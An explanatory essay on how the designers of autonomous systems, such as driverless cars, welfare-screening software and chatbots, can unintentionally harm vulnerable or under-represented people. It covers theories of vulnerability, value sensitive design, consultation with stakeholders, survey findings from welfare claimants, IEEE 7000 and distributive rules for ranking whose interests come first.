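# Protecting vulnerable and under-represented people from unintended harm in the design of autonomous systems

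## Who is vulnerable, and how a well-meant design can harm them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses actions or makes decisions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, delivery robots, chatbots and software that screens welfare claims. Designers who want such a system to be safe and fair can still build one that harms people, often people they knew little about or people who could not easily cope with the harm. Preventing this depends partly on engineering and partly on deciding whose needs the design has to meet.

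### A wheelchair at an intersection

In 2015 Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Canada, tested a set of machine-learning models for guiding cars through intersections. She tested them on the case of a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards, effectively but very erratically. Treviranus recounts in *We Count*, a talk from the pandemic years, that every model would have driven on and run the friend over. The developers suggested that she come back once the models had been trained on more data about wheelchair users. She tested them again after they had been trained on a great deal of such data, and they still chose to drive on, with greater confidence.

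This is an anecdote and should be treated as one. The talk names no developer or model and doesn't give the number of trials, and the details vary between tellings. Moura (2022), in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, a brief for an American disability rights organisation, calls the case anecdotal evidence and adds that the system failed to recognise the woman as a person. Treviranus (2017), in *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, describes a friend who moves in the same way, but the friend is a man named Adam and the article does not mention the 2015 intersection test. At a conference covered by the Austin Monitor, a speaker told of driverless cars in Toronto actually running into wheelchair users, which may be a separate event or an exaggerated version of the same story.

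So the case doesn't show how often cars make this mistake. It is still useful because the two versions describe different faults. In one, the detector does not recognize a woman in a wheelchair as a person. The developers had this fault in mind, and adding more pictures of wheelchair users was a sensible remedy for it. But in Treviranus's own account, the models had learned that people in wheelchairs move forward, and each additional ordinary example made them more confident in a wrong prediction.

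### Vulnerable, under-represented, marginalised

A vulnerable person is more likely than others to be harmed by a given system, or less able to avoid the harm or recover from it, because of their condition or circumstances. An under-represented group appears too rarely in the data, the tests or the design team for its needs to shape the system. A marginalised group has little power or standing in society, and therefore little say over the institutions it depends on. Writers often use these terms interchangeably. The legal theorist Martha Fineman complains that people often use "vulnerable" to mean marginalised, oppressed or simply weak.

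The categories overlap, but a person can belong to one and not another, which matters for design. Women are about half of humanity but can still be scarce in a particular dataset. Moura singles out disabled women, along with disabled people of colour, as especially under-represented in the data that developers use for driving systems. A wealthy man is not marginalised in any ordinary sense, but after an earthquake he may be injured, cut off and dependent on an automated emergency line. *Familiar ethical issues amplified*, an interview study with members of research ethics committees, describes heightened vulnerability as likely for everyone in a place that a disaster has struck, with a double burden on those whose position was already precarious.

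People can also be vulnerable when data about them is plentiful. *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices* (Martinez Pandiani, Streefkerk and colleagues, 2026) examines children who appear in their parents' monetised YouTube videos. The abundance of footage is part of what exposes these children. A team that treats "vulnerable" and "under-represented" as synonyms will respond by collecting more data, which would expose them further.

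### Labels and layers

The older way to identify vulnerable people is to keep a list of groups. Research ethics committees, which review studies on human subjects, have tended to classify certain populations as vulnerable and require extra protection for their members. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues point to European research-funding templates that often reduce the question to a tick-box about vulnerable participants, with a space for safeguards. A designer who takes this approach lists the vulnerable groups, finds out which users belong to them (by checking ages, say), and applies stricter rules to those users.

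Lists of vulnerable groups are easy to apply, and they can protect people before anything has gone wrong. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), an article on chatbots that speak in a caring, human manner, criticises such lists at length but concedes that for children there may be no substitute. A chatbot can shape what a child expects from relationships without any sign of this appearing in the conversation, so age is the only warning available. The article objects to relying on lists alone. It gives the example of a user who is seventy-eight, lives alone, manages heart failure and is grieving a spouse. Rules for the old, the ill and the isolated may all apply to this user and may conflict. Applying the strictest rule every time leads to more and more restrictions, and applying whichever rule matches first makes the protection arbitrary. Circumstances also change, so a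 person who belonged on no list in January may belong on one by March after losing a job or receiving a diagnosis.

The bioethicist Florencia Luna proposed in 2009 that vulnerability instead comes in layers. In her example, which *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* retells, a woman becomes vulnerable if she lives in a country that limits women's reproductive rights, not simply because she is a woman. Being poor and illiterate adds further layers, making her more vulnerable than a wealthy, educated woman in the same country. A change in circumstances can remove a layer.

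A layer of vulnerability is a disposition, so it can exist before it causes harm, as glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Luna (2019), in *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability*, therefore stresses identifying the condition that would activate a layer. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* calls this condition a trigger. Some layers also cascade, so that one harm brings on others. A family that wrongly loses a welfare payment might miss the rent, then lose its home, and with it the postal address it needs to appeal.

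Luna's account requires more of a designer than a list does. *Layered vulnerability and researchers' responsibilities*, a study of research with Kenyan adolescents living with HIV, sets out her method in three steps: describing the layers, judging how serious and how probable each one is, and dealing most urgently with the worst, including those that cascade. At the intersection, a designer using this method would ask who crosses the road in a way the model does not predict, and what the car does then, instead of asking whether disabled people have been covered. That question applies to the woman in the wheelchair, and also to a child running after a ball or a drunk man walking backwards. The Kenyan study also found that some sources of vulnerability may only become clear once a project is under way, so designers may not be able to finish this work before launch.

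Fineman goes further than Luna. Fineman (2008), in *The Vulnerable Subject*, moved the focus from discrimination against particular groups to the institutions through which a society manages vulnerabilities that all its members share. Fineman (2021), in *Universality, Vulnerability, and Collective Responsibility*, argues that vulnerability is "universal and constant" because everyone has a body and depends on other people throughout life. Fineman therefore objects to labelling some populations vulnerable, which implies that the rest are invulnerable. Fineman (2017), in *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality*, allows that this shared vulnerability takes different forms in different people. Fineman does not deny that discrimination exists or that particular injuries deserve a remedy, but argues that vulnerability is the wrong concept for singling out those who have suffered.

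Lawmakers have to write rules with an ordinary person in mind, and Fineman argues that they have imagined someone far too self-sufficient. Software teams also design for an imagined ordinary user. A designer who applied Fineman's argument would assume that any user may at some point be ill, frightened or dependent, and would build protections into the default instead of adding exceptions for special groups.

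Critics in research ethics have objected that a concept that applies to everybody loses much of its use. If a team has the budget to test only twenty scenarios, universal vulnerability does not help it choose which ones. The objection is less damaging to Fineman than it sounds, since her theory is about what a state owes its people and was not meant for ranking test cases. But a designer also needs something like Luna's layers.

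The objection to labels is more serious, because labels can harm the people they are supposed to protect. *Ethical challenges in global health-related stigma research* notes that a label is hard to remove, that it can deepen an existing stigma, and that the usual form of protection is to leave the group out of research altogether. *Shared decision making in mental health* adds that researchers then learn little about the group, which ends up less protected than before. The vulnerable label can therefore cause under-representation. For example, a company that bars psychiatric patients from its trials out of caution will know least about how its product affects them. Xu and colleagues add that labels override what people say about their own needs, and that labelled users face restrictions even where there is no risk, while unlabelled users in real trouble get no protection.

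Their compromise keeps group membership as one reason for raising the starting level of protection and bases the rest on the situation. They define the situation as the user's condition, the content of the exchange, the pattern the relationship is forming, and the product around it, including its memory and commercial incentives. This seems right for most design work, but it requires a system to observe people closely enough to infer their situations. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues faced the same problem when a journalist asked for help counting the children in monetised family videos, using face recognition and emotion detection, as evidence for stricter regulation. Protecting the children from exposure this way would have meant processing their faces with more software.

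### Three routes to unintended harm

Unintended disadvantage arises when a system serves or treats a group worse than others without anyone intending it. The best-known cause is too little data. Some people leave few digital traces, while others appear in the data until analysts remove them. Treviranus describes how routine cleaning of datasets discards unusual records as noise, and many of these records come from people with disabilities. A voice-controlled system trained on almost no impaired speech will fail to understand a user with cerebral palsy, who may have the most to gain from voice control. Researchers have also measured similar gaps in pedestrian-detection software.

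Optimising for the average result can cause the same harm even when the data is available. As a hypothetical example, suppose one pedestrian in a thousand moves in a way that a model always gets wrong, and the model errs on 1% of everyone else. Halving the error for the rare group lowers the overall error rate by 0.05 of a percentage point. Reducing everyone else's error from 1% to 0.9% lowers it by about twice as much, so training to minimise average error tends to favour the majority. Treviranus pictures human needs as a starburst, with about 80% of them clustered in the middle and the other 20% scattered around it. Predictions are accurate in the middle and wrong at the edge. The backwards wheelchair is a better example of this problem than of missing data, because the retested models had plenty of wheelchairs to learn from.

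Unintended exploitation arises when a system does better on its own measure of success because of a person's weakness, although nobody intended this. For example, a developer might tune a companion chatbot to keep people talking. Lonely users respond most strongly to warmth at any hour, so the tuning favours whatever keeps them talking, and the hours they spend with the chatbot may crowd out friendships that would have relieved their loneliness. Xu and colleagues emphasise that the pattern can do harm even when each message is kind and appropriate. They also cite cases in which companion systems supported isolated people and eased suicidal thoughts, so warmth alone is not the problem. Exploitation is hard to detect because a dependent user appears in the company's figures as a satisfied one, whereas a speech recogniser that fails a disabled user at least produces an error that someone could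 count. A later section works through the mathematics.

### Why autonomy makes these harms worse

Humans also misjudge people who are unusual. When Adam reaches an intersection, well-meaning pedestrians sometimes grab his wheelchair, turn it round and push him back onto the sidewalk. Putting a human in charge therefore doesn't rule out such mistakes, but a human might notice that something looks odd and can stop.

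An autonomous system often removes the person who could step in when something goes wrong. In a first-person account on the site of the National Center on Disability and Journalism (NCDJ), a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair describes the arrival of delivery robots at the University of Pittsburgh. Over the summer, a human handler usually walked a few feet behind each robot. Then the number of robots grew and the handlers disappeared. One afternoon, while crossing a busy four-lane street, the student found the way blocked by a motionless robot that a handler could have moved in seconds.

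Designers cannot fully replace that handler with better instructions, because every set of instructions has gaps. People fill them with common sense, whereas a machine acts on whatever assumptions its design contains. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Software that builds a controller from this rule may report that the task is impossible, because nobody has ruled out walls that move and hit the robot. Adding the assumption that walls stay still solves the problem, but a human worker would not need to be told this. A model can also learn assumptions from data without anyone writing them down, such as "wheelchairs travel forwards".

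Scale adds to the problem. If one human driver misjudges Adam, the next may well do better. If every car in a city runs the same model, they all misjudge him in the same way, at every crossing. One correction can reach the whole fleet at once, but someone first has to learn that it is needed, and a developer who has never met a person like Adam has little reason to look for the error.

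## Finding out who is affected and what they want

A developer who has never met a person like Adam can arrange to meet one. This requires a systematic way of finding people, because those harmed by a system often never use it. A team that asks them too late, or asks others to speak for them, can end up confident in a wrong answer.

### Value sensitive design

Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington began developing value sensitive design in the mid-1990s. It is arguably the most widely used method for bringing human values into technical work. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life. That can include something as ordinary as morning tea, but the method focuses mostly on values with moral weight, such as privacy and fairness. The IEEE 7000 standard sets out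 a comparable process for engineers.

A team using the method moves back and forth between conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. The conceptual part is desk work in which the team decides whom the system might affect, which values are at stake and what a word like "trust" means in this project. In the empirical part, the team interviews, surveys or observes those people, and may have to redo the desk work afterwards. In the technical part, it examines which values the mechanism itself favours. For instance, blurring the picture on a video link between offices favours privacy, but a sharp picture makes it easier to know who is at their desk.

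The distinction between direct stakeholders, who use a system, and indirect stakeholders, who feel its effects without using it, comes from this method. An early project by Kahn's team shows why the distinction matters. The team tested whether a large screen with a live view of a fountain plaza could replace an office window. The office workers were the direct stakeholders. In early results, people looked at the screen as often as at a real window, but the real window did more to relieve mild stress. A study of users alone would have missed the people the camera filmed crossing the plaza, so the team also surveyed 750 passers-by and interviewed 30 people in depth. More women than men were concerned about privacy, whether the pictures went to a nearby office or to Tokyo. Among men, those who had walked through the plaza worried more than those who had sat in front of the screen.

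Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, also ask designers to write down their own values separately from those of the project and the stakeholders. The designers of an urban growth simulation, for example, personally leaned towards environmental protection, but the project was committed to treating economic development even-handedly. The designers scheduled regular design reviews to keep their leanings in check.

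Almost anyone can be an indirect stakeholder of a public system. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) notes the criticism that marginalised people can be overlooked in such a broad category. Friedman and colleagues advise listing as many indirect groups as possible, then giving priority to those the system affects strongly, particularly where a moral issue arises, or to large groups it affects somewhat. This could put a mild inconvenience to millions ahead of a severe harm to a few hundred. Luna's rule of starting with the worst harms is a better guide to who should come first.

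### Drawing up the list

A list that starts from users will miss bystanders, people whom the system refuses and people who cannot use it at all.

Every pedestrian is a bystander to driverless cars. *Social inclusion & autonomous vehicles* (Lisinska, Malcolm and Kleinman, 2022), a report on a workshop at King's College London, points out that a car may fail to recognise a pedestrian who is signalling to it because she uses a wheelchair, moves slowly or wears non-Western clothes. A deaf or blind pedestrian may miss the car's sounds or lights. Some bystanders are people at work. For example, a team building a phone app for bus passengers realised that it also had to consider the drivers.

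People a system refuses are easy to overlook because they drop out of its records. A wrongly rejected claimant who gives up looks the same in the data as someone who no longer needed the money. An agency planning a system like Amsterdam's welfare check would need to seek out and talk to people whom investigators had wrongly suspected.

The British rules discussed at the King's workshop let a car steer itself on motorways at up to 37 miles per hour, provided the driver could take over within ten seconds of a request. Lisinska and colleagues observe that this offers little or nothing to people whose disabilities prevent them from driving, although promoters of driverless cars often name them as beneficiaries. *Advancing Autonomy for All* (Severs, 2025), a doctoral thesis on shared driverless vehicles, started instead with older people, women and disabled people. The resulting concepts let passengers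 summon a vehicle from a public call point or with a hand gesture, as well as through an app.

The same person can appear on the list more than once. A city planner who uses a traffic simulation also lives with the roads that get built. In a study of a phone app for monitoring teenagers, researchers asked participants to imagine being first a parent who uses the app, and then a parent whose child is friends with a monitored teenager.

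Friedman and colleagues want a team to explain why it includes some groups and leaves out others. Anyone who later judges the work should first ask why the team left groups out, because those groups aren't there to object.

### Recruiting people and deciding what they can change

Official registers often miss people who avoid officials. For *AMINA*, Mokhberi, Das and Ahmed (2026) interviewed 27 people who run charitable groups among Iranian immigrants. Many such groups are informal and coordinate over messaging apps such as Telegram, partly because sanctions and political tension make registration hard. A team that invited participants from a list of registered charities would miss the informal ones. Mokhberi and colleagues then held a co-design session, in which participants proposed features for an AI assistant, and seven more interviews to evaluate the prototype. Recognition for unregistered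 groups became one of the design goals.

Participants also need to be paid. Ajmani and colleagues gave each of their 12 interviewees a $25 gift card for about an hour. Travel, childcare and lost wages can easily exceed that for someone on a low income. Some benefit systems count such payments as income, so a team should check before offering one. Payment does not remove the fear of speaking up. Friedman and colleagues discuss low-level employees who have little control over a system they must work with, and ask that such people be able to contribute with as little risk as possible. Claimants have good reason to be polite when the benefits agency itself interviews them, so an independent interviewer will probably hear more.

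Before the first session, the team should write down which decisions participants can change, such as the goal, the data, the appeals process or the launch date, and whether they can stop the project. Bondre, in an essay for the Technical University of Munich, writes that developers commonly settle the problem and the technical approach before asking communities to comment on a set of options. Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025), in *Which Humans?*, would instead begin with the problem itself and allow that the answer may not involve AI. Ajmani and colleagues argue that people must be informed before they can truly consent, and that beyond consent they need agency, meaning the capacity to shape what comes of their participation. A well-run consultation can obtain consent without giving participants agency.

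People also find it hard to say what they want from a machine that does not exist yet. Researchers studying the security of implanted heart devices therefore showed patients mock-ups of ways to carry the device's password, including a bracelet, a tattooed barcode and a tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light. They kept the mock-ups crude so the designs would look open to change. Severs had participants try vehicle interiors in full-scale mock-ups and in virtual reality.

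Participants' accounts from such sessions rarely fit into a spreadsheet. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, a paper based on interviews with 18 people who run participation projects in machine learning, describes how hard it is to combine participants' messy, contextual accounts with the structured data that a model needs. Objections are the most likely to be lost when accounts are converted into data, so the team should keep them in the participants' own words, with a note of what it did in response.

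### What welfare claimants want, and what others think they want

In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan measured how far a well-meaning majority can misjudge the people a system serves. They surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about AI that decides welfare claims faster than public servants but wrongly rejects more claims.

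The first survey had 987 American participants, about 20% of whom received benefits (claimants). Each participant saw 36 combinations, in which the AI decided one to six weeks faster than the usual eight weeks but made 5% to 30% more wrongful rejections. They marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves, and the rest tried to answer as someone from the other group would. On average, people accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. Claimants were on average 5.9 points less willing than non-claimants to accept the AI. Non-claimants who tried to answer as claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points, while claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points.

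Both groups guessed badly in that survey, and it included few claimants. The British survey was a better test. Its 1,462 participants were split almost evenly between people who received Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, and people who did not. Participants predicting the other group's answers earned three pence for each guess within five points of that group's average. The gap in willingness between the groups was similar, at 5.7 points. Claimants guessed almost exactly right, with an error of 0.9 points that was not statistically different from zero, but non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points. Even though they were paid for accuracy, their guesses were only about a quarter of the way from their own group's average to the claimants' average. Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that knowing a claimant, having claimed other benefits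 or expecting to claim soon made the guesses better.

They also told some British participants that claimants could appeal to a human. The participants believed this, but it had no statistically significant effect on their preferences. Promising a right of appeal is therefore unlikely to reduce claimants' reluctance much, though an appeal may still be valuable to someone who has lost a payment.

The third survey complicates the obvious explanation that claimants are more afraid of mistakes. In this survey, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, with no human option. Compared with non-claimants, claimants gave about 9% less weight to errors and about half as much weight to speed. Non-claimants who answered as if they were claimants overestimated how much both mattered to claimants. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to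 recognise. The AI programs in the surveys differed only in speed and accuracy, apart from the right of appeal in the British survey, so the answers can't be used to identify those other things. An agency would have to talk to claimants to find out.

These differences are modest on a 100-point scale, and the choices were hypothetical. The participants also came from an online research panel, which leaves out claimants who are rarely online, and they may have the most trouble with an automated service. Still, the British result is good evidence against the habit of asking colleagues to imagine themselves as claimants.

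In Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a press release about the study, Dong calls it a "dangerous assumption" that average opinion represents everyone with a stake. An invented example shows how the average misleads. Suppose that 20% of people are claimants, that 30% of claimants accept a system and that 60% of everyone else does. A perfectly representative survey will report

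0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 60% = 54% support,

although 70% of claimants object. A larger sample would only estimate the 54% more precisely. The agency has to report claimants separately, and it needs enough of them to do so. A random sample of 100 people contains about 20 claimants, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way. Deliberately recruiting 200 claimants reduces it to about six.

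The same arithmetic applies to value dams, a technique from value sensitive design. The team drops any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose. Researchers have used a threshold of around 7% to 10%, though Friedman and colleagues call the right threshold an open question. If a group makes up 2% of stakeholders, all of its members can strongly object without reaching 7%. The threshold protects small groups only if the team applies it within each group.

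### Personas, simulated users and spokespeople

Teams often use substitutes for real participants to save time and money. The cheapest is a persona, a short profile of an imaginary user. *PrivacyMotiv* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to write personas of vulnerable people, such as a survivor of abuse, and stories about how a design might harm them. The paper starts from the example of a Spotify feature that shows users what their friends are playing, which Spotify built after more than 7,000 requests. One man noticed that his former partner listened only in her car, so he could tell when she was going somewhere. The requests had come from people who wanted to see their friends' listening, and nobody had asked what the feature would be like for the people whose listening was shown.

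In a trial with 16 professional designers, Chen and colleagues found that participants identified 59% more privacy problems with the tool than with their own methods, and proposed 70% more design changes. That is a useful gain for an inexpensive exercise early in a project. But the trial compared the tool only with the designers' usual practice, so it doesn't show how many problems actual survivors would have found. Chen and colleagues also warn that personas can rest on stereotypes. To limit this, they gave each persona a single main vulnerability, but this leaves out people with several, such as a seventy-eight-year-old who is ill, bereaved and living alone.

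A team can go further and have a language model answer questions as a simulated claimant. This scales to thousands of interviews and may reveal a misunderstanding that nobody had considered, but it is weak evidence of what claimants want. Like the non-claimants' answers in Dong's surveys, the simulated answers are guesses about claimants' views, and the team cannot tell which are accurate without asking claimants.

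Advocacy groups know the history of a problem and can speak more bluntly than an individual who depends on the agency. Friedman and colleagues would turn to advocates when members of a group cannot represent themselves, as may be the case for people with advanced dementia. But advocates tend to know their own members best, and the informal groups that Mokhberi and colleagues studied show that an official invitation list can miss many people.

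Professionals who work with a group see many cases and know where procedures break down, but they also have interests of their own. Mihalcea and colleagues argue that developers of child-welfare systems need to involve caseworkers as well as foster children and foster families, and caseworkers should be listed as users, not as substitutes for the families. The King's workshop on driverless cars brought together civil servants, manufacturers, academics and charity representatives. They produced a sensible list of risks to pedestrians and concluded, among other things, that manufacturers should involve pedestrians before design begins.

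### Participation without power

A team can do all of this and still build what it had always intended to. *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, by Sloane, Moss and colleagues, distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label data or correct a model's output already participate through that work, often without recognition. The 2020 version of the paper warns of "participation-washing", in which a company cites such involvement as proof of good conduct, and argues that participation as justice has to be genuine and long-term.

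The criticism goes back to 1969, when Sherry Arnstein, writing about American city planning, ranked forms of participation on a ladder by how much power they gave citizens. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places user surveys and one-off consultations on the middle rungs, which Arnstein called tokenism because people can speak but nobody has to act on what they say.

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, try to explain why consultation repeatedly fails to change projects even where officials mean well. Agencies have to document participation, and their forms have room for attendance figures and coded comments but not for "do not build this". Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap and trace it through 22 documents on three American systems. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the choices that mattered about a child-welfare screening tool were made during procurement,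 before any engagement with the community. Detroit's police surveillance programme went through a fully documented process that changed nothing, and Tawana Petty, who had organised against it for years, described herself as "beyond exhausted". Oakland, where an ordinance gives the community a say over police surveillance technology, is a partial exception, although the ordinance's organisers saw a loophole in its clause on urgent circumstances.

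Pandey and Saxena chose these cases to illustrate different forms of the trap, so the cases do not show how common it is. They also treat Oakland's partial success as a refinement of their theory, which makes the theory hard to test. Neither objection affects the practical point for someone running a consultation, which is that the agency will have no refusals on file if the record has no place for them.

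One reply is to publish what happened to each contribution. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that links contributions to changes in the system and records stand-ins separately from the people they represent. Publishing a response takes few resources and lets outsiders check whether anyone listened. But it does not oblige the agency to agree, and Pandey and Saxena would expect the ledger to favour whatever is easy to log.

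A budget of their own gives participants more independence. Claimants could hire an engineer to examine the system instead of relying on the agency's account of it. Workers in the early Scandinavian participatory design projects had stronger support, because trade unions backed them and could hold out for a legal agreement. *The urban right to AI* suggests rights to audit a system and agreed conditions for pausing it. *Participatory AI* (2025) adds that where the imbalance of power is severe, people may need tools for resisting a system as well as a say in decisions about it.

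A veto is the strongest of these powers and the hardest to assign. In the invented example, giving claimants a veto would let the 70% who object overrule the 30% who would rather have a decision sooner, some of whom may be behind on the rent. A panel of a dozen claimants would also need to show that it represented the rest. A narrower veto, such as one over the rate of wrongful rejections or over launching without a way to appeal to a human, would be easier to justify than a veto over the whole project.

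## Deciding whose interests come first when values conflict

Even a team that has consulted the right people will usually face more demands than one design can meet. A delivery robot that stops whenever a pedestrian comes near is safer for blind people but makes customers wait longer for their meals. Value prioritisation means deciding which values a system serves first when it cannot serve them all. It also involves choosing between people, because two groups can appeal to the same value. A driverless bus that brakes hard to avoid a child in the road may throw an elderly passenger to the floor, so a team that has put safety first still has to decide whose safety takes priority.

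Better engineering can remove some of these conflicts, and a team should look for a way to do so before it ranks people's interests. Spiekermann (2023), in *The 10 Principles of Value-based Engineering*, gives the example of the full-body scanners that airports installed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The scanners could expose intimate details of passengers' bodies, and for a while it seemed that passengers had to give up privacy for security. One manufacturer then replaced the image with a stick figure. A European competitor later let passengers keep their hands down, because standing with raised arms made people feel like suspects. Spiekermann presents this change as a gain in dignity and comfort, but it also helps anyone who cannot raise their arms.

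### From a list of values to requirements

The IEEE 7000 standard gives organisations a process for dealing with ethical values while they design a system. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) approved it in June 2021, and the international standards organisations ISO and IEC then adopted it as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). Much of the process comes from value-based engineering, a method whose main developer, Sarah Spiekermann, was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard.

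In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) describe a process for identifying and ranking values. The team sketches the system and the setting in which people will use it, then asks stakeholders three questions, each taken from a moral theory: what good and harm would follow if the system were used everywhere (utilitarianism), how it would affect people's character in the long run (virtue ethics), and which principles matter so much to them that they want society to preserve them (duty ethics). A fourth question can draw on the region's philosophical or religious tradition. A specialist called a Value Lead helps sort the answers into core values, such as privacy, and the more concrete qualities that make up each one, such as informed consent. Leaders and stakeholder representatives rank the core values, and the team turns each quality into requirements.

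The value a company ranks first can change what its product is for. In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, Spiekermann and Winkler describe working with a telemedicine start-up whose doctors would see patients by video and refer them to specialists. Stakeholder representatives named 253 possible benefits and 214 possible harms, and grouping these into 14 core values took several days. Spiekermann and Winkler recommended putting knowledge first, which would have made the platform a place for doctors to help each other with difficult cases. The chief executive chose equality instead, so that any patient could reach a good specialist regardless of money or insurance.

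Equality then had to be turned into requirements the company could act on. One was that doctors should take no less care with uninsured patients, and a simple way to support this was to keep insurance status off the doctor's screen. Another was that specialists would treat the patients the platform sent them. Software could not ensure this, so the company would have to recruit specialists willing to treat poor patients at an affordable price.

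Each requirement should have a testable threshold. The team also identifies threats to meeting the requirement and adds a control against each one. A document called the Value Register uses a numbering system to link every requirement to its core value. Anyone judging the work can pick a vulnerable group and look in the register for a requirement that protects it, with a threshold and a test result. If there is none, the company has not built its commitment to equality into the design.

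### What the standard leaves to judgement

Leaders and representatives rank the core values using seven criteria:

1. Stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm.
2. The organisation does not use people merely as a means.
3. Its leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking under their own principles.
4. The ranking respects the organisation's stated ethical principles.
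5. The organisation can commit to the ranking in its business mission.
6. The ranking preserves the environment as far as possible.
7. The organisation has considered existing ethical guidelines.

These criteria do not mention vulnerable people or give extra weight to people who are worse off. Vulnerable people are considered mainly at the earlier stage, when the team gathers views from a wide range of direct and indirect stakeholders. Spiekermann and Winkler want that group to include critics of the system and representatives of minorities. The start-up's list included older people without internet access and uninsured members of foreign minorities who did not speak the national language. Spiekermann and Winkler also say that executives should not impose a ranking without the representatives' true consent, and that law and human rights agreements set the outer limits.

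The method therefore gives vulnerable people a voice and some legal protection, but it includes no rule for how far their interests should outweigh other people's. ISO/IEC/IEEE state that the standard's processes do not prescribe what is ethical, cannot guarantee an ethical system, and include no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness.

Small groups can be disadvantaged even before values are ranked. The start-up's analysts identified core values by counting how often people named them, and Spiekermann and Winkler warn that frequent values can overshadow more essential ones. A worry that only wheelchair users raise will come near the bottom of such a count. Spiekermann and Winkler propose that the value expert rely on personal judgement and then check the result with the representatives, but this works only if the expert recognises that the worry is important.

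Spiekermann and Winkler also suggest that many conflicts are less serious than they look, because some values are naturally higher than others. They rank respect above efficiency because they see efficiency as good only as a means to something else. This ranking is hard to apply in a welfare office. The agency may see a faster decision as mere efficiency, but it can keep a claimant who is behind on rent from losing their home.

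A student exercise in Vienna shows that a team's priorities can depend on whom it asks. One group of students read a list of common ethical values and concluded that privacy was the main problem with a clothing shop's plan to track older customers' locations. Another group visited the shop without reading the list. The customers they met cared most about getting help quickly and would give up some privacy for it. Spiekermann and Winkler use the case to warn against starting from lists, and note that the later legal check could make privacy a higher priority again. But the students interviewed people who were already in the shop, so they were less likely to hear from anyone who would stay away because of the tracking.

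The evidence that the process works is limited. Spiekermann reports that participants in case studies named 16 to 19 values each on average, whereas ordinary product plans cover four to seven. The method's own developers ran these studies, and they did not measure whether the finished systems harmed fewer people.

A standard can set a firmer priority. In a December 2021 draft on age verification, IEEE (2021) says that when rights conflict, the best interests of the child are paramount. IEEE also recognises that a technology's owners usually have the most influence over it, while users may only be able to accept or refuse it. The rule settles a conflict between a child's interests and a company's revenue, but not between a child's privacy and that child's safety. *Consumer vulnerability*, a 2022 ISO standard, covers how service providers should identify and respond to vulnerability, and a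 team using IEEE 7000 could take requirements from it.

### Five rules and one example

Ranking values doesn't settle how much one group should give up for another. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for deciding this, and an example shows where the rules differ. Suppose 100 people will use a voice-controlled system, and five of them have impaired speech. Design A gives the 95 a benefit of 10 each and the five a benefit of 2 each. Design B gives the 95 a benefit of 9 each and the five a benefit of 7 each. In the table, g sets how strongly priority weighting favours people who have little.

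| Rule | What it compares | Design A | Design B | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total benefit | Sum of all benefits | 960 | 890 | A |
| Priority weighting, g = 1 | Sum of logarithms | 222.2 | 218.5 | A |
| Priority weighting, g = 1.5 | Weighted sum | −67.15 | −67.11 | B |
| Maximin | Lowest benefit | 2 | 7 | B |
| Guaranteed minimum of 5 | Whether everyone reaches 5 | No | Yes | B |
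| Equal outcomes | Gap between the groups | 8 | 2 | B |

#### Greatest total benefit

Utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill defend maximizing total benefit. This rule has a claim to fairness because it counts a unit of benefit the same whoever receives it. The economist John Harsanyi added an argument based on not knowing one's own position. Someone who did not know which of the 100 people they would be could expect a benefit of 9.6 from design A and 8.9 from design B, and so would have reason to choose A.

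John Rawls objected that this rule treats separate people as if they were one. A person may sensibly accept pain today for a larger gain tomorrow, but here some people lose and others gain. Choosing A over B takes five units from each person with impaired speech so that everyone else can have one more. The rule would allow even larger sacrifices if enough people gained a little. Software teams often follow the rule without choosing it, because training a model to minimise its average error works in much the same way.

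#### Priority weighting

Priority weighting counts a gain for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known statement of this view. A common formula for it is

W = sum of u^(1−g) / (1−g),

where u is each person's benefit. When g is 0, W is simply the total. At g = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the natural logarithm of u takes its place. As g grows, the people with the least matter more and more, and the rule approaches maximin.

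At g = 1, A still scores higher than B, even though an extra unit for someone at 2 counts five times as much as one for someone at 10. Moving from A to B gives the five people 25 units in total and takes 95 from the others, so B scores higher only if each unit gained counts, on average, more than 95/25 = 3.8 times as much as each unit lost. With logarithms, it counts only about 2.4 times as much on average, because each extra unit counts for less as the five people rise from 2 to 7. B overtakes A only when g reaches about 1.49.

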